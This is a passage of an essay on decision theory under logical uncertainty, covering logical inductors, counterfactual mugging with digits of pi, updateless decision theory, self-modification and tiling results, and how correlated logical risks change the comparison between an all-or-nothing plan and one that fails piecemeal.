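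The rich trader that kept Garrabrant's agent from taking the 10 could not do so here. A hypothesis can make a promise only about the option it recommends, so it cannot make another option look worse. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 0 has no effect.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet the criterion by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent takes the highest bidder's option, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that repeatedly earns less than it bids loses money until it can no longer outbid the rest. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up without limit over time, so even one that has done badly can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance paid out each round shrinks towards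 zero, which stops the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount is not enough.

If one option on each round has a payoff that an efficient program can guarantee, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. It therefore learns to take the ½ in the offer above, and to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent would. It also learns to handle logical coins, such as a distant binary digit of pi. Given a choice between a fixed sum and the value of the digit, it eventually takes the digit when the sum is below ½ and the sum when it is above ½, provided no efficient program can predict such digits.

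Many standard learning rules always end in defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but two of these agents can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the reward for the current round. However, the theory guarantees each agent only the payoff it could secure against the worst possible opponent, which is 1 in the twins' table, and both can meet the criterion with average payoffs barely above that.

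These guarantees all concern averages over an endless series of decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell us, in practice, at what odds to bet on something like Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Their agent must eventually learn to treat a digit of pi as a fair coin, but it need not do so at the start. It also has to test any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, however dangerous the recommended action. This is harmless if every reward lies between 0 and 1 and another decision always follows, but the theory does not cover actions that end the series.

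The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues took another approach, which does apply to a fixed amount of computing power. In their theory of bounded optimality, a designer looks for the program that would do best if installed, out of all those a given machine could run. The designer is outside the problem and can compare programs without supposing that any of them outputs something it doesn't. But finding the best program is generally very hard, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that the designer may face the same paradoxes if other parties can predict the design.

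A guarantee about averages is of little use to an operator who has only one network to build. An agent that satisfies the criterion can still go wrong on the one day that matters to her, just as a logical inductor can.

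## Whether to keep to a plan once the logical fact is known

Suppose the operator has chosen Plan L, and somebody refutes C before the engineers install the plan. She should switch to Plan I, and she will do so whether she follows the policy that looked best before the refutation or chooses again from scratch.

An agent's earlier policy can differ from the choice she would make afresh after learning the logical fact if someone else's behaviour depends on what she would do in a case that didn't arise. For example, someone who bets on an unproved conjecture may lose once the proof is out. Paying then gains her only a good reputation and freedom from legal trouble, but the winner would never have accepted the bet without expecting her to pay. Decision theorists study a similar puzzle without courts or reputations, where the only remaining consideration is that the other party's behaviour depends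 on whether they expect her to pay.

### A mugging with a digit of pi

The puzzle is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Omega, which reliably predicts what agents do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent a much larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid when asked. The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which takes its problem from Wei Dai, replaces the coin with the parity of a distant digit of pi.

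| | Digit even | Digit odd |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that would pay | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| An agent that would refuse | 0 | 0 |

An agent that can't yet compute the digit gives each parity a credence of ½, so the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. By the time Omega asks for the $100, the agent has enough computing power to prove that the digit is even. Paying is now a certain loss, because the agent is as sure that the digit is even as it is that 2 + 2 = 4.

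Paying is the better policy at any credence in "even" below 100/101, or about 99%, so the exact odds hardly matter. CDT and EDT agents refuse even with a physical coin, because they judge the act by the credences they have when Omega asks. A UDT agent pays in that case, because paying looked best before the toss. Critics might call the test unfair to agents that update. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* counts a problem as fair to an updateless agent if the payoff depends on what the agent would do on any observation, including those it never makes. A defender of updating can ask for a narrower test, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does on the observations it actually makes.

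### Writing the program in advance

The main argument for paying with a logical coin imagines an AI that has to write its own successor.

1. The AI must write a program P that will face Omega's offer, and the AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
2. The AI can't compute the digit, but P will be able to.
3. All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked, so the AI only has to supply one bit.
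4. Supplying "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
5. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all will accept this bet, so it writes a program that pays even when it holds a proof that the digit is even.

If the AI planned to refuse after computing the digit, it would do better to replace itself with P beforehand. An agent that never wants to replace itself therefore seems to have to act forever on the credences about mathematics that it had before it did the calculations. The post calls this conclusion startling. The agent would have to keep accepting bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

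The argument is hard to fault as advice to a programmer. One reader thinks fixed credences are very likely the right answer to what kind of AI to write, but treats what decision theory to follow oneself as a separate question. That second question is harder. A government might have good reason to build a system that retaliates automatically against a nuclear attack, but it doesn't follow that retaliating makes sense once the missiles have landed. Similarly, the programmer installed "pay" because the digit might be odd, and P knows that it isn't.

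Another objection to paying is that Omega could have picked a digit it already knew to be even, whereas it can't control the toss of a physical coin. If the agent's credence that Omega cheats in this way is *r*, the policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *r*) − 100*r* dollars. This is positive until *r* reaches about 98%, so an agent should refuse on these grounds only if it is nearly certain that Omega cheats.

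### What would the agent have done?

Suppose the digit is odd. Omega must work out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and the agent had verified this. One reader objects that this question has no answer, because an agent that checks correctly will find that the digit is odd. Omega could suppose that the agent miscalculated, but then it would be predicting a faulty agent. If the agent never checks, Omega can avoid the problem by lying to it about the digit. Otherwise Omega needs a logical counterfactual, as the agent did when choosing between the 5 and the 10.

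One possible answer is to split the agent's program into a part that computes the parity and a part that decides what to do with the result. Omega can then read "if even, pay" in the second part without supposing that the first part ever returns "even".

Another reader generalises this into a rule that Omega should go by the shortest proof of what the agent would do. If the digit is odd, arithmetic proves both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because the supposition is false. The first statement follows from the agent's code, perhaps in a thousand steps, but the only way to prove the second may be to compute the digit, which might take a billion. Omega should therefore treat the agent as one that pays.

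The reply to this proposal is that the rule can fail when the parity of the digit has a very short proof. Then "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" has a short proof too, and an agent with a long program may be unable to shorten the proof that it pays. It would lose the $10,000 however firmly it was disposed to pay. The rule's defender answers that a fact so easy to prove is a poor substitute for a coin flip, since the agent would have known it when choosing its policy and would not have agreed to pay. This deals with the extreme cases, but the rule still makes Omega's verdict depend on how the length of the agent's program compares with the length of a calculation about pi, which seems to have little to do with whether the agent would pay. A form of the Troll Bridge problem also counts against using proof length to judge logical counterfactuals in general.

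Omega can avoid the impossible supposition by making its prediction before it knows the digit. Suppose nobody can compute the digit on Monday and everybody can on Friday. On Monday, Omega forms a credence *q* that the agent will pay on Friday if the digit is even. On Friday, Omega gives the agent $10,000 × *q* if the digit is odd, and asks for $100 if it is even. An agent that Omega can rely on to pay still expects $4,950 on Monday, and still faces a certain loss on Friday if the digit is even. The objection therefore applies to one version of the story, but the conflict between Monday's policy and Friday's choice remains in this one.

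### A discovery about every world

Other readers accept that Omega's question makes sense but dispute whether updateless reasoning applies to it. An ordinary UDT agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. If it opens a box and finds it full, it learns that it is in one of the full-box worlds. The worlds where the box is empty are still in the collection, and the agent's policy still has to do well in them. One reader points out that when the agent calculates the parity of a digit, it instead learns what every working calculator in every world will show. It has learned something about the collection itself, which changes the value of each whole policy. The reader doesn't know how an agent should balance its earlier view of the policy against its later one, but tentatively concludes that the agent shouldn't pay.

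Against this objection, a reader imagines a safe that contains some ordinary empirical fact and whose combination is the answer to a hard calculation. To someone who hasn't done the calculation, not knowing what is in the safe feels exactly like not knowing the answer. This is a good reason to use the same kind of credence for both, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what happens to the alternatives once the facts are known. With a physical coin, there is a possible world in which the agent's willingness to pay earns $10,000, but there is no such world when the digit is even.

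How much it matters that a digit replaces the coin depends on why someone would pay in the ordinary puzzle. Someone who pays because she cares about people in other possible worlds or quantum branches no longer has that reason, but someone who pays because the policy looked best beforehand has the same reason in both cases.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* tries to use other digits of pi in place of the missing worlds. Its agent judges each strategy by its average payoff over a long series of muggings that use consecutive digits. About half the digits are odd, so paying averages about $4,950 per mugging and refusing averages nothing. The agent can know the digit it faces, but it acts as if it didn't know which mugging in the series it was facing.

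The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose the series. If the series includes only the even digits, paying yields −$100 on average, even though Omega's offer about this digit is the same. The post compares choosing a series to choosing a prior and suggests preferring the broader series, but acknowledges that it has no universal one. The operator had similar trouble when she tried to find the probability of C by counting cases.

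### A fact the predictor doesn't know

The second obstacle in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is a more general version of the conflict. The agent again chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows the value of a bit *b*, while a predictor that is otherwise much more powerful assigns probability 1/2 to each value. If *b* is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would take the $5 bill if *b* were 0.

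| Policy | Total if *b* = 0 | Total if *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the 5 if *b* = 0 and the 10 if *b* = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |

An agent that decides after learning *b* always takes the 10. If *b* is 0, no reward is available, so taking the 5 would cost it 5 dollars. If *b* is 1, the reward depends on what it would have done if *b* were 0, which it can't change by what it does now. The predictor foresees this and never gives the reward. Before learning *b*, the agent would rather commit to taking the 5 whenever *b* is 0, even though it will then know that this gains it nothing.

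The predictor's question makes sense here because the agent receives *b* as an input, and the predictor can work out what the agent would do if given a false value. Garrabrant calls the agent's wish to commit itself a failure of reflective stability, meaning that an agent using the theory would prefer to use a different theory.

Garrabrant thinks that situations like this come up all the time. Someone with no secret may still refuse to say whether she has one. Refusing can be awkward and gains her nothing on that occasion, but if she answered whenever she had no secret, her silence would reveal when she had one. Poker players bluff for a similar reason. People face these situations repeatedly, so concern for their reputation may be enough to explain their behaviour, but Garrabrant's agent would need to behave this way even if it faced the predictor only once.

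A Bayesian agent could keep to its plan by going back to the credences it had before it learned the logical fact *b* and using them to choose a policy. A logical inductor can't easily do this, because its later prices don't come from its earlier ones by ordinary updating on evidence. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried a variant of the inductor. The resulting agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but it needed to be updateless about the results of computations.

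*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests running a logical inductor for a short time and using its prices to choose a policy for how to use what a longer run discovers. If the short run gives each parity of the digit a probability of about ½, the agent adopts the policy of paying and keeps to it. This handles several of the problems that seem to need updateless reasoning, but the post expresses doubt that it offers the insight of a real solution.

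One difficulty is deciding how long the short run should be. If it is too short, the prices may be nonsense, since the theory allows a logical inductor to price C at 0 on day 23. If it is too long, the prices already reveal the digit, and the agent adopts a policy of refusing. A run that is short enough for one digit may be too long for another that is easier to compute.

### Where to stop updating

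An agent that is fully updateless about logic treats a calculation like a coin toss. It has no reason to rewrite itself and can profit from any bargain it could have foreseen. But in one sense it never learns. Suppose Omega comes back every week with the same offer about the same digit. The calculation is the same each time, so the agent pays $100 a week for the rest of its life, for the sake of $10,000 a week in a world that it proved impossible long ago. It also never corrects a poor original credence. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which an agent changes some of the probabilities it uses to judge policies without fully updating on the evidence, but it is hard to specify which changes to allow.

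A second position is to update on computations but not on observations. An agent that does this pays when Omega tosses a physical coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi. In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a reader defends this view by arguing that the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly and still cooperates in the Newcomb-like problems that are likely to occur. Muggings with logical coins are probably rare, and an agent that expected one could commit in advance.

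Soto replies that no sharp line separates computation from observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Soto also says that an agent would have to decide whether to bind itself before it had thought much about anything. The reader answers that a designer can draw the line easily enough by counting what arrives from outside as observation and what the agent works out internally as computation.

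This makes the position precise, but the result is strange. If the agent reads the digit off a trustworthy calculator on the desk, it has made an observation, so it should ignore what it has learned and pay, but if engineers move the calculator's circuit inside the agent, it should refuse.

An agent can also update on everything, as CDT and EDT agents do. Another reader of Soto's post points out that such an agent need not break any plans. Philosophers call an agent sophisticated if it predicts what it will do later and plans around that. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse to pay Omega, so it never plans to pay. A resolute agent plans to pay and keeps to that plan.

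Wei Dai replied that the sophisticated agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it had the chance before the toss, and so doesn't endorse its own way of deciding. Philosophers similarly ask whether a decision theory is self-recommending, meaning that it counts itself among the theories one may use. The reader agreed that sophisticated choice might fail this test. But he thought it sounded question-begging to call an agent unstable simply because it would benefit from commitments, and he asked whether such instability was really a fault. A person who locks away her savings because she expects to be tempted to spend them isn't obviously using the wrong theory of choice.

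*Coherent Care* rejects the proposal to end the dispute by saying that updateless theories are about which policy is best and the others are about which act is best. It treats a decision problem as a test of a decision procedure, and judges the procedure by its average performance. The test counts only if the agent's credences match how often events occur in the problem. In the ordinary mugging, paying does better by this standard because the coin lands each way in half of the runs.

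The result doesn't carry over automatically to a logical coin, because a digit of pi is the same in every run. If the digit is even, the agent that pays loses $100 every time and never gets the $10,000. Paying has the higher expected value only if one averages over both parities, using a prior that leaves the digit uncertain. *Coherent Care* acknowledges that UDT needs a source for its prior, and that UDT's supporters still have to decide which mathematical truths the prior should contain. CDT and EDT avoid this difficulty because they need only the agent's present beliefs and, for CDT, causal information.

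### When two updateless agents meet

Soto's own argument is about the hope that very advanced AI systems will avoid harmful conflicts with one another by being updateless. He illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which each side can yield or stand firm. Suppose each side gets 2 if both yield and loses 10 if neither does. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. For an agent that can study the other's program, what the other will do is partly a logical fact.

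In a game of Chicken, an agent that yields whenever it finds that its opponent will stand firm avoids the crash, but gives the opponent a reason to stand firm. It may therefore want to commit to an action before working out what the opponent will do. If its prior credence that the opponent will yield is 0.95 whichever action it commits to, then the expected value of standing firm is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35 and that of yielding is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95, so it commits to standing firm. If the opponent has the same prior and does the same, both lose 10.

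Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of FDT, replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. It can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't harm it unless somebody punishes it specifically for having learned. Soto agreed and said that "scared of information" had been a caricature. He sees the problem as whether an agent should let its action depend on a given piece of information. Doing so lets it respond well to its opponent, but may also let the opponent exploit it. The agent has to decide this from its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

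Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. A capable enough agent will beat a human at Go, because the difficulty of that task is fixed. But improving doesn't make it easier for an agent to beat a copy of itself, since the copy improves too, and Soto thinks bargaining between equally advanced agents may be more like playing against a copy. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that such agents will usually fail to agree. The crash in the example requires both agents to be badly wrong about each other. Neither would have stood firm if its credence that the other would yield had been below 11/12. Still, being updateless doesn't prevent the crash, and neither agent can correct its prior by thinking further once it has committed.

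### Agents that keep their own decision rule

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that could rewrite itself would not want to. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. Earlier work on tiling studied agents that must prove their actions are good, for which Löb's theorem is an obstacle. Demski and colleagues study agents that weigh probabilities, which do not face this obstacle.

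They consider two versions of UDT. Write $\pi$ for a policy, $\pi^*$ for the policy the agent actually follows, and $E_p$ for an expectation under its prior $p$. UDT 1.0 chooses an action separately for each observation $o$:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a E_p\bigl(u \text{ given } \pi^*(o)=a\bigr).$$

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi E_p\bigl(u \text{ given } \pi^*=\pi\bigr).$$

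In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red on the other occasion. Under UDT 1.0, the expected value of red is 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and that of green is 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it presses red. Under UDT 1.1, it compares whole policies and presses green both times.

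Demski and colleagues first prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, and by fairness the two are worth the same. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent has to leave some of its thinking for later.

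A UDT 1.0 agent leaves some decisions for later, but it could want to modify itself to escape traps like the red button. The second theorem rules out these traps by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy looks at least as good when judged separately. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it nearly assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

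In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. It needs to know that it will choose by UDT 1.0, but not which action it will choose later. Each self-modification may change only one other decision, and must be worth the same as an outwardly identical act by an agent that would have made that decision anyway. The theorem also assumes that separate choices fit together, and that the agent expects at least as much from its future best choice as it would if it knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. A logically uncertain agent usually doesn't know how good its best choice will be, so the theorem assumes away much of the difficulty.

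They also describe a version of counterfactual mugging that helps show when an updateless agent should use what it has learned. Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. Omega asks for $10 if the real toss lands heads, and gives the agent $100 if it lands tails and the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay when the probability of heads on the real toss is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight practice tosses, that probability is 9/10, so the agent should pay. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12, so the agent should refuse.

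Suppose instead that Omega bases the chance of a reward on what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, weighting each series by its probability. The agent should then ignore the practice tosses and always pay, because the coin is fair on average. An updateless agent therefore uses exactly the information that Omega holds fixed when working out what the agent would have done.

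The same principle explains why the operator should drop Plan L when somebody refutes C. Her policy for the case where C is false affects neither what she gets if C is true nor how likely C is to be true, so her old policy and her fresh choice agree. The principle would also let a logically uncertain agent correct a bad early guess in most situations, while still paying Omega when its payment in one case affects its reward in another.

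Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to build such an agent. A coin toss has a clear list of possible observations, but no such list captures how an agent's beliefs change as it thinks about C, so they propose treating its entire state of belief as the observation. But a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence stating all of those prices is much longer than any sentence it has priced. They describe a modified inductor, due to Sam Eisenstat, that deals with this problem, and they conjecture that further conditions would make a version of the third theorem possible.

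*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript, tries to weaken the chess-move assumption using the learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues. It first shows that if an agent underestimates the value of its future best choice by at most some amount, it will not prefer any self-modification to staying as it is by more than that amount. It then argues that this underestimate shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns from repeated decisions. Nobody appears to have checked the proofs independently. The version of this argument that makes the fewest assumptions about payoffs requires the agent to try every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, which the manuscript accepts is impossible for an agent that decides only once.

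## Comparing a plan that works everywhere or nowhere with one that fails piecemeal

Plans L and I both average 90 working stations, but they differ in how far the total is likely to fall from 90. This spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Plan L leaves 100 stations running with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, so its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90²) = 30. For Plan I it is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. Plan I will usually leave between 84 and 96 stations running, while Plan L can't produce any total in that range.

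### What the water is for

The operator can't tell whether this difference matters until she knows what each total is worth to her.

| What she needs | Plan L | Plan I |
|---|---|---|
| As many stations as possible (average number working) | 90 | 90 |
| All 100 (probability) | 0.9 | about 0.00003 |
| At least 80 (probability) | 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| At least one (probability) | 0.9 | almost 1 |

If each station serves its own village, and every village matters equally, the two plans are equally good. If the stations stand in a row along one pipeline and water can't get past a failed one, she needs all 100 to work. Plan I then succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, so she should choose Plan L. If the stations feed a city that can manage with 80, Plan I is much safer. If they feed a hospital that needs only one, Plan I is safer still, since it fails only if all 100 stations do, which has probability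 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Plan I is better for any requirement up to 86 stations, which it meets with probability 0.93. At 87 that probability drops to 0.88, below Plan L's 0.9, so Plan L is better when she needs 87 or more.

Whether correlation between the stations helps therefore depends on whether each extra working station is worth more than the one before, in which case Plan L is better, or less, in which case Plan I is. For example, suppose stations help each other in a drought, and the value of the network is the number of pairs in which both work. Both stations in a pair work with probability 0.9 under Plan L and 0.81 under Plan I, so of the 4,950 pairs, an average of 4,455 work under Plan L and about 4,010 under Plan I.

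Someone can also dislike spread for its own sake while valuing every station equally. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. As Wilkinson explains in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, one starts with the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, Plan L is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81 stations and Plan I is worth about 88.

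### Why repetition doesn't average out a logical risk

People who take many small gambles can often ignore the spread of each one, because good and bad luck roughly cancel. The same is true under Plan I if the operator builds 10,000 networks instead of one. The standard deviation of the fraction of stations that work falls from 0.03 for 100 stations to 0.0003 for a million. But if she installs the same program in all 10,000 networks, either all million stations work or none do, so the standard deviation is 0.3, the same as for a single station.

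The law of large numbers, which says that the average of many trials approaches its expected value, usually assumes that the trials are independent. If each of *n* stations works with probability *p*, and the results at any two of them have correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the fraction working, which is its standard deviation squared, is

$$p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Adding stations shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, the average result across an unlimited number of stations is about as unpredictable as the average across 100 independent ones.

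To value a plan whose parts share a logical risk, the operator should take each possible answer to the shared question in turn, work out what the plan is worth on average given that answer, and only then combine the results using her credence. If *N* is the number of working stations and *v* is what a total is worth to her, then

$$EV = Cr(C)\cdot E\bigl(v(N)\text{ given }C\bigr)+Cr(\text{not }C)\cdot E\bigl(v(N)\text{ given not }C\bigr).$$

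Suppose a third program leaves each station working with probability 0.95 if C is true and 0.45 if C is false, with the remaining breakdowns due to local faults. Each station still works with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. If the operator treats the stations as independent, she will assign probability 0.999 to at least 80 of them working. But at least 80 will almost certainly work if C is true and almost certainly won't if it is false, so the correct probability is 0.9. Her mistake would be to average over C before valuing the total, which is harmless only if value is proportional to the total.

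### When many agents choose alike

The same step matters in a debate about evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that in a vast universe, an agent's choice is evidence about what a great many similar agents elsewhere choose, and that an EDT agent should take their choices into account. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that such an agent has almost no room for risk aversion in moral decisions.

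Suppose she can either save one person from drowning for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves slightly more people on average. If she values saving *n* people at √*n*, the sure rescue is worth 1 and the gamble only √38/37, or about 0.17. Now suppose she can infer from her choice that 1,000 agents, herself included, choose the same way, and that their gambles are independent. Together, the sure rescues are worth √1,000, or about 31.6, and the gambles about 31.9 on average, so she should gamble. Wilkinson assumes that lives saved far away count as much as those saved nearby, and that the value of an outcome is the simple sum of the values of the good and bad things in it. A person's attitude to risk then applies to that sum.

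One could object, as defenders of EDT do in the smoking case, that she learns about the other agents from her own desires, so her choice adds no evidence. Wilkinson replies that her choice is also evidence of how agents like her respond to those desires. The argument also holds if some agents tend to choose the opposite of what she does, provided they are a minority.

The argument has gaps if there are only finitely many agents. A sufficiently risk-averse agent may need more repetitions than there are agents, and for some attitudes to risk, no number is enough. She may also still prefer one of two options with exactly equal averages, like Plans L and I, however often she repeats them. But Wilkinson notes that leading theories of cosmology imply infinitely many similar agents. In that case, the option with the higher expected value is certain to turn out better overall, so even a very cautious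 agent should prefer it.

All this depends on the gambles being close enough to independent. Wilkinson considers a choice between saving one person for certain and a 0.5 chance of saving three, where one agent's success is evidence that the gamble also works for others. A version of the law of large numbers that Sergei Bernstein proved in 1927 still applies if the correlation between trials approaches zero. Wilkinson finds this plausible, because the more distant other agents are, the weaker the evidence their results should give us about our own.

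Treating the gambles as independent seems reasonable for accidents and weather, but an arithmetical claim is either true everywhere or false everywhere. Suppose the gamble works only if some unproved arithmetical claim D is true, and the agent's credence in D is 0.5. If *n* agents take the gamble, they save 3*n* people or nobody. Its value is 0.5 × √(3*n*), or about 0.87√*n*, compared with √*n* for the sure rescues, so the agent should refuse it however many others choose with her. If the gambles were independent and *n* was large, they would save close to 1.5*n* people, which is worth about 1.22√*n*, and she should accept.

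Most real risks probably lie between these extremes. Agents who reason alike will make some of the same mistakes, for instance, but their local luck will differ. Suppose the gamble succeeds with probability 0.8 if D is true and 0.2 if it is false. For large *n*, the agents save about 2.4*n* people in the first case and 0.6*n* in the second. The average value is 0.5 × √(2.4*n*) + 0.5 × √(0.6*n*), or about 1.16√*n*, so she should gamble after all. With so many agents, local luck averages out, and her caution applies only to the risk that D is false.

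### Death in every branch

Wei Dai used a similar comparison to argue that a 50% chance of death can be worse than a 75% chance. He was responding to *No Anthropic Evidence*, which describes a game that begins with a coin toss whose result the player doesn't see. If this original coin lands tails, somebody loads a gun. In each round the player either quits or tosses a coin of her own. Heads takes her to the next round. Tails triggers the gun, which kills her if it is loaded, and otherwise she goes free. If she quits, she has a 75% chance of dying, whatever the original coin showed. The problem is whether she should quit after tossing 1,000 heads in a row.

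She may feel that the gun must be loaded, since only heads could have kept her alive if it was. But a run of 1,000 heads is just as likely with an empty gun, so her credence that it is loaded should still be ½. She should play on, because her chance of dying is then 50% rather than 75%.

Wei Dai supposes that copies of the player in every quantum branch face the same game, and that the original coin lands the same way for all of them. The original coin stands for something like an unknown law of physics, which might make a particle collider destroy the Earth. The players' own tosses vary from branch to branch. If they all play on, there is a 50% chance that they all die, whereas quitting kills them in only some branches. Dai compares this to money, where a 10% chance of losing 100 dollars can be worse than an independent 20% chance if the 10% falls exactly when one is already poorest.

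A shared 50% chance of death leaves everybody or nobody alive, while an independent 75% chance for each person leaves about a quarter alive for certain. If nobody surviving is worth 0 and everyone surviving is worth 1, one should prefer the independent risk only if a quarter surviving is worth more than 0.5. Someone who values survivors in proportion to their number values a quarter surviving at 0.25, and so prefers the shared risk. Someone who values survivors by the square root of their share is indifferent, since √¼ = ½, so preferring the independent risk requires an even stronger concern to avoid losing everybody.

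Wei Dai compares two strategies. Under A, the player keeps tossing until the game ends. Under B, she does the same but quits if she reaches 1,000 heads.

| | Gun loaded | Gun empty |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | nobody survives | nobody dies |
| Strategy B | ¼ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the copies survive | ¾ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the copies die |

Strategy B saves a tiny share of the copies when all the others die, but kills three times as many when all the others survive. An agent who counts every survivor equally prefers A, by a margin of 2⁻¹⁰⁰² of the copies. An agent prefers B only if she values an extra survivor more than three times as much when almost everyone is dead as when almost everyone is alive. A utility function equal to the square root of the number of survivors easily meets this condition.

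A commenter on *No Anthropic Evidence* makes a stronger claim about someone who finds every halving of the survivors equally bad, so that her value is the logarithm of the share that survives. The commenter says she should quit as soon as her first toss lands heads. Another reader disagrees. He calculates an overall death rate of 62.5% for quitting then and 50% for never quitting, and says that taking logarithms can't change which is larger.

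| Strategy | Survivors if loaded | Survivors if empty | Average share | Average logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Quit after one head | 1/8 | 5/8 | 0.375 | −1.84 |
| Quit after two heads | 1/16 | 13/16 | 0.44 | −2.15 |
| Never quit | almost none | all | 0.5 | falls without limit as the game gets longer |

The first comment is right. The reader who disagreed averaged over the original coin before applying the logarithm, as the operator would if she treated stations that share C as independent. The comment also points out that this player should never quit if the coins are all quantum or all logical. With quantum coins, never quitting leaves half the copies alive for certain, more than any other strategy. With logical coins, either every copy survives or none does, so she only has to make survival as likely as possible.

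### Should the spread across branches matter?

The city has a reason to care how many stations fail together, because people whose own station is dry can drink from another. People in one branch can't drink from a station in another, so if the spread across branches matters, it must be because of what somebody values.

A person might want someone, somewhere, to remember human history or go on making music, and think that the first branch containing such people matters far more than the thousandth. She would rather that a machine which might destroy the Earth decided by a quantum coin than by a distant digit of pi, because the coin is certain to spare half the branches by weight. This preference is coherent and doesn't require her to misjudge any probability.

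But a life in one branch seems to be worth just as much to the person living it whether or not other branches contain survivors. Greaves's rule of caring about branches in proportion to their weight makes value linear in surviving weight, which rules the preference out. The preference also harms particular people. Under strategy B, a player who reaches 1,000 heads accepts a 75% chance of death when she could have had 50%, for the sake of a pattern across branches that nobody in any branch can see. And if the machine merely kicked a puppy, few people would mind which coin it used, so the preference is probably about extinction rather than spread in general. I find the case against the preference stronger, but someone who values humanity's survival somewhere for its own sake has a consistent reason to reject that case.

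A parallel dispute about public safety concerns catastrophe aversion, a preference for avoiding many deaths at once even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that this conflicts with wanting to share risks fairly. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. It seems fairer to give each an independent 50% chance of death. But that replaces one certain death with a 25% chance of none, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Anyone who prefers it and judges only by the number of deaths must therefore be willing to risk two deaths for an equal chance of none.

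*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports a survey on a related choice, between losing one unidentified person for certain out of a population of *N* and exposing all *N* people to independent risks of 1/*N* each. Most respondents showed catastrophe aversion, which favours the certain loss. Later research has found more evidence against this attitude than for it, so the survey is weak support for treating it as common sense.

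Keeney assumed that individual risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend his result to correlated risks and derive the conditions under which more correlation makes a situation more catastrophic. Both of the operator's plans are equally fair beforehand, because each gives every village a 90% chance of water. Afterwards, Plan L treats all the villages alike, while Plan I leaves about ten dry beside neighbours who have water. Someone who minds that inequality has a reason to prefer Plan L even if she fears total failure.

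### Relying on more than one unproved claim

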